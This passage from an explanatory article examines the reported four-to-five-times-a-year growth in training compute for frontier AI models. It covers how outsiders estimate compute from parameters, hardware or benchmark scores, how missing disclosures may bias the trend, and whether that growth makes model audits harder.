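# The growth of training compute in industrial AI models: the four-to-five-times-a-year trend and what it means for auditing

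## What is training compute, and whose models does the trend describe?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models, estimated in its 2024 study *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five per year since 2010. Forecasters use this growth rate to guess how capable future models will be, and European law uses a training-compute threshold to identify models that need closer oversight. Some people also infer from the trend that AI models are becoming harder to check.

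### How training works

Almost all leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, and these strengths make up most of the model's parameters (often called weights). Training sets the parameters. The model processes examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

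A language model's training examples are text cut into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, makes those changes, and repeats the process on more text. Every token requires some arithmetic for each parameter in use, so the total amount of arithmetic rises with the size of the model and the amount of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

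Developers first pre-train a model on a huge and varied collection of text, images or other data. Pre-training takes weeks or months and, for today's largest models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then, in post-training, they train the model further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

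Post-training used to account for a small part of training compute, but its share has risen in at least some models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that one kind of post-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step before answering, they cite a post-training share of about 20%. Epoch AI's database includes both pre-training and post-training in its figures for training compute.

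Running a finished model, such as when somebody asks a chatbot a question, is called inference. Inference uses the same kinds of chips as training and can use a great many of them, particularly when a model writes out long chains of intermediate steps. But it does not change the model's parameters, so the compute used to answer users does not count as training compute.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Bengio and colleagues note that people also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves or the speed at which a processor calculates. People confuse the units in a similar way, and this leads to errors.

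A FLOP is a floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is a count of these. FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed, the number of such operations that a machine performs each second. The two relate as distance relates to speed:

FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds

For example, OpenAI reported GPT-3's training compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) as both 3.14 × 10^23 operations and 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations done in a day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, and 3,640 petaflop/s-days come to 3.14 × 10^23. The same training compute would take about ten years on a machine sustaining one petaflop/s and about 36 days on a cluster a hundred times as fast.

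Some writers use the abbreviation "FLOPs" for a count of operations, and others use it for a speed, in operations per second. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes dropping it for this reason, and the discussion below the post gives an example of the confusion. Someone in a chat group had reasoned that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that GPT-3 had needed about 10^23, or ten million times more, and wondered why there was no human-level AI yet. But the brain figure (itself very rough) is almost certainly a speed, and the GPT-3 figure is a count. Dividing the count by the speed gives ten million seconds. On these numbers, GPT-3's training took as much arithmetic as one brain does in a little under four months.

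Lennart Heim, a researcher who has helped to measure the compute trend, said in the same discussion that readers often mistook his team's figures for a measure of performance. He doubted that the abbreviation was the only cause, since many readers were unclear about what the figures measured. The distinction also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a total count of operations, which a developer can reach in weeks with a fast cluster or in months with a slower one, even though no computer on Earth runs at 10^25 FLOP/s.

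### Orders of magnitude

Numbers of this size need scientific notation. 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and 3 × 10^23 is three times that. Databases and spreadsheets often print 3 × 10^23 as 3e23. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, which is called an order of magnitude. 10^25 is therefore a hundred times 10^23, though the two look similar on the page.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 serve as reference points throughout the literature. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 by Epoch AI's estimate, or some 67 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it was also the first model above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. In mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at roughly 5e26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4 and more than 1,500 times as much as GPT-3.

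### Growth rates and doubling times

Sources state the trend as a yearly factor, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude per year, which are equivalent ways of expressing a growth rate.

Suppose training compute multiplies by g every year. After t years it has multiplied by g^t. The doubling time is the t at which g^t equals 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives t = ln 2 / ln g in years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

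doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 4 this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.386, or 6.0 months, since growing fourfold in a year means doubling twice. For g = 5 it is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. For comparison, the table also includes the much slower growth in the decades before 2010, when training compute doubled about every 20 months (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*).

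| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (before 2010) | about 20 months | 0.2 | about 8× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.6 | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 | 3,125× |

"Four to five times a year" is a fairly wide range for forecasting. The doubling times at the two rates differ by less than a month, but over five years compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 at the lower rate and about 3,100 at the higher one. After ten years, the higher rate gives more than nine times as much compute as the lower one from the same starting point.

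Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the current growth rate of training compute for the largest language models as 5× per year, a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. It also puts total growth since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold. These figures are consistent, since a 10,000-fold increase takes about 5.7 years at 5× per year.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 allow a similar check. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4× a year gives about 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, and 5× gives about 3e25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2e25, falls between the two. The example shows how the growth rate works in practice, but it is an easy test to pass because Epoch AI derived the rate from data that includes both models.

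Growth of "5× a year" means that each year's figure is five times the previous year's, an increase of 400%, not 500%.

### Notable, frontier and industrial models

The trend describes models on selected lists, not AI models in general. Thousands of people train small models every day, and nobody keeps count. The main list behind the published growth rates began with 123 "milestone" systems chosen by Sevilla and colleagues, and Epoch AI has since expanded it. By late 2026 Epoch AI had 3,731 models on file and training compute figures for 1,429 of them.

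Within this database, 1,128 models count as notable. Under the current rules of Epoch AI, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 academic citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
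- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

The 2024 study used somewhat different criteria, with a lower threshold of 1,000 citations and no cost test. The cost test is worth examining because a model can qualify by being expensive, and expensive models tend to have used a lot of compute.

"Frontier" is a narrower label that depends only on training compute. In the 2024 study, a frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest at release. The overview page of *Data on AI Models* (2025) still uses the top ten, but the page defining the database's fields and the dashboard both use the top five. Under either definition, the threshold rises as models grow, and a model keeps the label after others overtake it. GPT-3 is still a frontier model because it was the largest of its day, although it used far less training compute than Grok 4. The "large-scale"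 label instead uses a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which more and more models cross every year.

An industrial model is one that a company trained, rather than a university or a public laboratory. Epoch AI classifies models by where their authors work, regardless of who owns the computers used for training. A model counts as industrial if its authors work for private firms, and as a collaboration if at least 30% of them come from firms and at least 30% from universities.

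Nearly every frontier model is now industrial, mostly because of money, although the two labels are independent in principle. Sevilla and colleagues date the change to late 2015, when AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, began a series of models trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of the time. Large corporations trained these models, and the paper says that bigger budgets "presumably" made them possible. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which compares academic and industrial laboratories, puts the cost of training widely used models at tens of millions of dollars or more. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions. Few university departments can spend that on a single project. A growth rate for the largest models therefore reflects what a small number of companies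 have chosen to spend, and those companies also decide how much outsiders get to see.

### The claim about auditing

An audit is an independent check of whether a model meets a stated requirement, for instance that a system for screening loan applications treats men and women alike. The argument that growth in training compute makes audits harder assumes that more compute makes models more complex, and that more complex models are harder to audit.

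Both links have some support in print. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) treats it as given that modern models are growing more complex, and says this makes their resource use harder to account for. It is referring to the complexity of the production process, which has several training stages and uses auxiliary models to generate data or score answers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) argue for the second link. They conclude that models with a large capacity, roughly the ability to fit any set of labels, are "particularly hard to audit robustly", and add that the capacities of modern models keep growing.

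These are two different meanings of complexity, and neither is the same as a FLOP count. A developer could double a model's training compute by training it on twice as much text, without adding any parameters or production stages. So the claim needs separate evidence that more training compute makes models more complex and that the added complexity makes them harder to audit.

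## How is a model's training compute estimated when its developer does not publish it?

The compute trend depends on a figure for each model, but the companies behind the largest recent models mostly keep theirs private. Outsiders can estimate it by counting the arithmetic operations that the model's size and training data require, by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran, or by working backwards from the model's test scores. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Amodei and Hernandez introduced the first two methods in a 2018 post for OpenAI and applied them to 15 systems. Epoch AI has since added the third.

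### Counting operations

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations come from the forward pass, in which the model processes the text and makes its prediction. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running sum.

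The other four come from the backward pass, in which the training program works back through the layers to calculate how to reduce the error. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, to determine how to adjust them. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because that result is used in the calculations for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Adjusting the parameters adds few, since the program usually does it only once per large batch of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) states the rule in this form. Epoch AI found that the backward pass can in theory take between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass, but twice as many is typical for deep networks that learn from large batches.

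For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues calculated OpenAI's published figure, 3.14e23, with the same multiplication, using a slightly more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. So even a "disclosed" figure can be calculated from the model's design rather than measured on the machines. Brown and colleagues left out attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because it typically accounted for less than 10% of the total. Attention's share grows with the length of the passages, so leaving it out matters more for models that train on long documents.

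The formula uses the parameter count as a stand-in for the number of connections each token passes through, but the two can differ. Image models often reuse the same parameter at many positions in a picture, so the formula underestimates their compute. Google's T5 has separate halves for reading and writing, and each token passes through only one, so Brown and colleagues counted three operations per parameter instead of six.

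The difference is largest for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI therefore counts only the active experts, according to *Estimation*, its documentation page on methods. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, described it as having more than a trillion parameters, not all active at once. Details that leaked at the time put the total at about 1.8 trillion, the active share at about 280 billion per token, and the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats. The formula gives 2.2e25 FLOP with the active parameters and 1.4e26 FLOP, more than six times as much, with all of them.

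Synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model, is a problem because the formula covers only the new model's training. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. If the generating model has three times as many active parameters as the new model, generating the text takes as much arithmetic as training on it once. The final training run is then only half the total, before counting the compute used to train the generating model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that mixing real and synthetic data can sometimes make training five to ten times faster. A developer that does this may move much of the arithmetic out of the run that outsiders count.

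### Chips, time and utilization

Someone who knows the hardware can skip the model's design altogether:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization

Chip manufacturers publish peak speeds, but outsiders usually have to guess utilization, the share of the peak speed that a training run achieves. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers operation counting to the hardware-based estimate when it has enough information to do both.

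For GPT-4, the hardware details come from the same leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites SemiAnalysis for about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. A repost of the SemiAnalysis text, *GPT-4 Tokens*, adds a utilization of 32% to 36%, and partly blames the low figure on a great many failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Taking the middle of the range for time and one third for utilization:

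- 25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.2 × 10^6 seconds
- 7.8 × 10^18 × 8.2 × 10^6 = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed
- one third of that = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.9e25 and the high ends 2.4e25. This agrees well with the 2.2e25 from operation counting, but both sets of inputs come from one leak, so the agreement doesn't confirm much. Another SemiAnalysis article, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), repeats the total of about 2.15e25 and the 90 to 100 days but gives the number of chips as roughly 20,000, which would require a utilization of 40% to 44%. Somebody may even have calculated the total first from parameters and tokens and then worked out the utilization by division, in which case the hardware figures are no check on the total at all.

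Other research depends on these numbers. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) calculates GPT-4's carbon footprint from 57 million chip-hours, a figure from Epoch AI's data that equals exactly 25,000 chips running for 95 days.

Meta's Llama 2 70B is a better test because Meta published both its chip-hours and its dataset size. Epoch AI estimates 7.7e23 FLOP from 1.72 million A100-hours at an assumed 40% utilization, and 8.4e23 FLOP from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens.

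Chips fall short of their peak speed because they sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware breaks down. Patel and Nishball calculate that in a new cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the first network failure would come after about 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% of peak speed as the typical utilization for large training runs. Its older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, cites figures from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. More recently, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured 56% in a much smaller project with 128 H100s, while Patel and Nishball report up to 40% for trillion-parameter runs.

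These percentages can mislead when an outsider knows only how many chips a developer had and for how long. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, estimates that training took 6.74e24 FLOP and around 6 million chip-hours, or about 32% of an H100's peak speed. But the chip-hours exclude failures, downtime and other overheads. With these included, the developers think 4,096 chips would need about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers utilization to 21%. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed the usual 30% to 50% utilization, would estimate between 9.5e24 and 1.6e25 FLOP. That is 1.4 to 2.3 times the developers' figure, and most of the range is above the EU's threshold of 1e25, although the model itself is below it.

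The estimate also depends on the format of the numbers used in training. Developers once trained models mostly with 32-bit numbers, but have since moved to 16-bit and sometimes 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. An H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is twice its peak with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the estimate. For MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on a single chip, Epoch AI says the unknown format could change the answer by a factor of four. Operation counting avoids this guess. But Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, and equal FLOP totals from 2016 and 2026 may represent rather different amounts of work for a chip.

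Reinforcement learning makes the hardware calculation less reliable because the model has to generate answers before the training program can score them. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must load the active parameters from memory, which can take much longer than the arithmetic. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s running a trillion-parameter model for a single user, with every parameter active, would run at under 5% of their peak speed. Generating many answers at once raises utilization, but it still tends to be lower than in pre-training.

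*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a smaller language model, describes post-training as slowed by text generation, frequent synchronization between chips and small batches. Its developers assumed that utilization varied even before post-training, with 21% for pre-training, 14% for training on long texts and 8% for an intermediate stage. They estimated a total of 5.7e22 FLOP. Assuming 40% utilization for all of the model's roughly 253,000 chip-hours would give 1.1e23 FLOP, about twice as much.

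Operation counting is also difficult for reinforcement learning, because an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated during training, including those in answers the developer discarded. The outsider can't work this out from the size of the pre-training dataset.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

For many commercial models, outsiders know neither the size and data nor the chips and time. They can still test the model. Models with more training compute tend to do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so a score gives some indication of the compute behind it. Epoch AI's procedure for language models has four steps:

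1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. Take the score of the model in question and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Repeat this for all available benchmarks and use the median.

In its simplest form, an S-shaped curve of this kind and its inverse are

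score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b)))

log C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

where C is training compute, and a and b are numbers that set the curve's steepness and position. The second formula shows why a benchmark becomes less useful once models have nearly mastered it. Near the top the curve is almost flat, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in compute. Going from 96% to 98% moves log C about nine times as far as going from 50% to 52%. A few badly worded questions could then alter the estimate considerably.

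To test the method, Epoch AI took models with known compute, left each out of the curve-fitting in turn, and estimated it from its scores. Four of the results were:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |

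Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a model of GPT-3's scale from one of GPT-4's, but not to apply a legal threshold. For example, the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B is above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, while the known figure is below it.

DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error of the four because the method attributes good scores to compute, and some models get them through better data or a better design. Those improvements let a developer reach the same score with less training, so the curve overestimates the compute. Model size can also be a poor guide to performance. The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

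Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation when they answer, which raises their scores without any additional training. It also excludes models released later than the reference group, because they have probably benefited from newer techniques and their estimates would be too high. Epoch AI gives no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. The method needs a steady supply of new models with known compute, and leading developers now provide few of them.

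Image and video models don't have suitable common benchmarks. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's Sora was trained with more than 1e25 FLOP because people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 1e25, and because OpenAI had more computing power. This evidence supports a guess that Sora passed 1e25 FLOP, but not an estimate of how much compute it used.

### How large the errors are

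Epoch AI labels its records with one of three levels of confidence, each of which stands for a 90% interval:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 either way
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31

A compute figure is rated Confident if the developer reported it, or if it is a hardware estimate in which only the utilization is unknown, because utilization usually falls in a narrow range of 30% to 50%. A figure with several unknowns is rated Likely. A figure is rated Speculative if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished inputs, as in the documentation's example, GPT-4.

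Taken literally, the Speculative range for GPT-4 runs from about 7e23 FLOP, little more than twice GPT-3's figure, to 6.5e26, more than the estimate for Grok 4. The leaked inputs give a far narrower range, 1.9e25 to 2.4e25, but it is reliable only if the leak is accurate. The calculation can't confirm that it is, so neither range describes very well what outsiders know about GPT-4.

For some models, Epoch AI calculates an individual uncertainty interval by drawing many random values for the uncertain inputs, such as utilization and the price of renting a chip, and looking at the spread of the results. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, the 90% interval for spending on training compute was $5 million to $51 million.

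These wide ranges are less of a problem for estimating a trend than for estimating a single model's compute. Errors that are as likely to be high as low partly cancel out over many models, and the trend covers several orders of magnitude. Errors that are mostly in one direction and grow or shrink over time do not cancel out.

### Which models are missing

Most models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, and the inputs needed to check one are often even scarcer. The database has the number of chips for 23% of models, the training time for 15%, and the utilization for only 2% (63 models).

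Gaps in disclosure are serious among the models that matter most for the trend. The AI Index counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which OpenAI and Google produced 31. It reports that those two companies and Anthropic no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that US developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) identifies training compute as one of the subjects on which companies are most secretive. The AI Index says that compute "can be estimated independently", but operation counting and the chip-time calculation require the missing details.

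Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models. The developer announced the figure for one of them, Inflection-2. Epoch AI calculated seven more from parameters and data. Eight, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure and are listed because Epoch AI thinks they probably exceed the threshold. The other 17 figures come from hardware details, benchmark scores, remarks about cost, or a mixture of these. The figure for Inflection-2.5 is based on its developer's statement that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, so any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over to it. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

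Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, listed 81 models with training compute estimates above 1e23 FLOP and another 86, including Claude 3 and Sora, that might have exceeded it but lacked confirmed details. They also warned that laboratories may train large models without announcing them.

Leading companies disclose less than they used to, so any bias from missing models is likely to be concentrated in the most recent years, which could distort the estimated growth rate. If models had always been missing in the same proportion and at the same relative size, every year's figure would be off by a similar factor and the growth rate would be largely unaffected.

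Leaving out the largest models makes growth in frontier training compute look too slow. If the largest run of the year has no public estimate, a smaller one takes its place among the top five or ten. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year for five years, and the largest run at the end uses three times as much compute as the largest one with an estimate. Comparing the first and last years would then show growth of only about 4× a year. Something similar may already have happened with parameter counts. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but according to the AI Index, this probably understates the real growth because the leading companies have stopped reporting.

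Leaving out small models makes the growth trend across all notable models look steeper. Epoch AI searched most thoroughly for models above 1e25 FLOP, checking companies with a lot of hardware and the top of leaderboards. Small commercial models with no published details are less likely to get an estimate, and their absence raises the average for recent years. Benchmark-based estimates also raise the estimated growth rate if they overstate the compute of newer, more efficient models. Failing to count the compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning lowers the estimated growth rate.

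The four-to-five-times figure describes frontier models, so the very large models missing from the data are the greater concern. They suggest that the published rate is more likely to be too low than too high, though this is not certain, because an undisclosed model may not be large. Transformer reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, although the pattern of earlier GPT releases would have implied about 1e27 FLOP for GPT-5. Grok 4, a 2025 model, still had the largest public estimate in mid-2026. Either its competitors had trained something larger without revealing enough for an estimate, or they were using their chips for other things.

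## Where does the figure of four to five times a year come from, and how firm is it?

Estimates of training compute vary by several orders of magnitude, even among models released in the same year. To get a growth rate, a researcher has to choose a list of models and a period, then fit a trend. Researchers have chosen differently, and since 2018 their rates for the largest models have ranged from less than 1.5 times a year to more than 10. Epoch AI settled on four to five times a year in 2024, after comparing several lists and periods.

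### Fitting a line

If training compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. A graph of the logarithm against time is then a straight line:

log C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, and the logarithm is to base 10. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, so the yearly growth factor is 10^b.

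Real models lie above and below any such line. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b for which the squared vertical distances between the points and the line have the smallest total. The slope is then

b = sum of (t − average t) × (log C − average log C) ÷ sum of (t − average t)²

Models from the beginning and end of the period influence the slope most, because their dates are furthest from the average. As an example, here are five of the largest models of their time, with compute figures from Epoch AI:

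| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 23.49 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 24.40 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 25.32 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 25.70 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 26.70 |

The two sums come to 9.32 and 14.53, so b is 0.64 and the growth rate is 10^0.64, or about 4.4× a year.

Researchers usually use the bootstrap, a resampling method, to estimate how much this rate depends on which models happen to be on the list. A computer picks a model at random from the list of five, does this five times, allowing repeats, and fits a new line to the models it picked. A draw with GPT-4 twice and no PaLM gives 4.2× a year, and one with GPT-4 twice and no GPT-3 gives 4.7×. The computer repeats the process about a thousand times, and the middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval.

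With hundreds of models, the confidence interval around the growth rate can be narrow even though individual models lie far from the trend line. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. Resampling the same models doesn't correct for an unrepresentative list or a growth rate that changed partway through the period.

### From ten times a year to four

Amodei and Hernandez made the first well-known measurement in 2018, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to the Go program AlphaGo. That is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.4 months, which they described as roughly a factor of ten each year. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. In 2019, OpenAI added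 systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012.

The 3.4-month doubling time soon proved too fast. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. These are evidently GPT-3 and AlexNet. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlexNet, the largest model when GPT-3 was released would have used about 140 million times as much as AlexNet. The actual 600,000-fold increase works out at 5.7× a year.

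With a longer list of models, Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training compute had doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to early 2022. The later rate is equivalent to growth of 4.4× a year. The 95% intervals for the doubling times were 17.0 to 29.3 months and 5.0 to 6.2 months. To calculate them, they repeatedly resampled the models and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates. The earlier rate is based on only 19 models and the later one on 98. Starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed the result.

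They then checked why their rate was so much slower than OpenAI's. From AlexNet to the program AlphaZero in December 2017, roughly the period OpenAI had covered, their own data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. From then until February 2022 it gave 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole period was 5.7 months, longer than for either part, because the trend line dropped between the two, from about 1e21 FLOP at the end of the first to about 5e19 at the start of the second. Amodei and Hernandez had stopped measuring at the high point before this drop.

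Sevilla and colleagues thought the best explanation was a separate series of very large company models that began with AlphaGo. When they split the data this way, training compute for ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months, while compute for the 16 large ones doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1), or grew 2.3× a year. But they had picked out the large models by eye and then found a numerical rule that reproduced their choice, and they acknowledged that other readings of the data were reasonable.

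The slowest published rate comes from a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues summarise. He compared AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017 and the end point of the fastest published trend, with GPT-3, the largest of 2020. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute, so he argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, looked for a slowdown among the largest models more systematically. He kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a straight line with a line that bends once. A bent line always fits at least as well, so he used measures that penalise the extra flexibility. One of them is the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC:

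BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

where k is the number of values the fit can adjust, n is the number of models, and L is the probability of the data under the fitted line. A lower BIC is better. Lohn treated a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence, and the bent line won by 32.

He thought the likely cause was that larger models cost increasingly more and brought smaller improvements. He also pointed to OpenAI's GPT series, in which the gaps between generations had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. According to Epoch AI, GPT-2 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Growth within the series had to slow, because no company could have kept multiplying its training compute by 100 every eight months. The last jump took almost three years, so growth slowed sharply to 4.5× a year, which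 is about the rate for the field as a whole.

### Epoch AI's 2024 results

For its 2024 study, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier. It fitted straight lines to the logarithms of compute and resampled the data to get the intervals. All the periods below end in May 2024.

| Models | Start of period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
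|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models (top 10 at release) | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top 10 language models, recent | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8 to 6.1 |
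| Meta's top models | July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8 to 10.1 |

(The study gives the intervals for recent language models and for Meta as 90% in one place and 80% in another.)

"Four to five times" summarizes these central estimates and has no uncertainty interval of its own. The estimates are near 4 for notable models since 2010 and frontier models since 2018, and near 5 for the largest recent language models and two of the three companies. Epoch AI recommends the range as a baseline for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

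The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists overlap. GPT-4 appears in the lists of notable models, frontier models, top language models and OpenAI's top models, so an error in the estimate of its training compute would affect at least four of the rates.

The company results are also less precise than the others. For each company, Epoch AI counted models that ranked among that company's ten largest at release. OpenAI's interval runs from 2.5× to 10.2×, which would fit growth much slower or much faster than the field's. For the five flagship GPT models alone, the rate was 10.9×, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. Anthropic had released too few models to study.

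Epoch AI also tested whether a single straight line fitted the data for notable models best. It compared that line with one that bends, one that bends and jumps, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. None of these alternatives fitted reliably better. But the bent line was preferred in 42% of the resamplings and the line with a jump in 46%, so the study could not rule out that growth had sped up.

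### AlphaGo and the 2018 break

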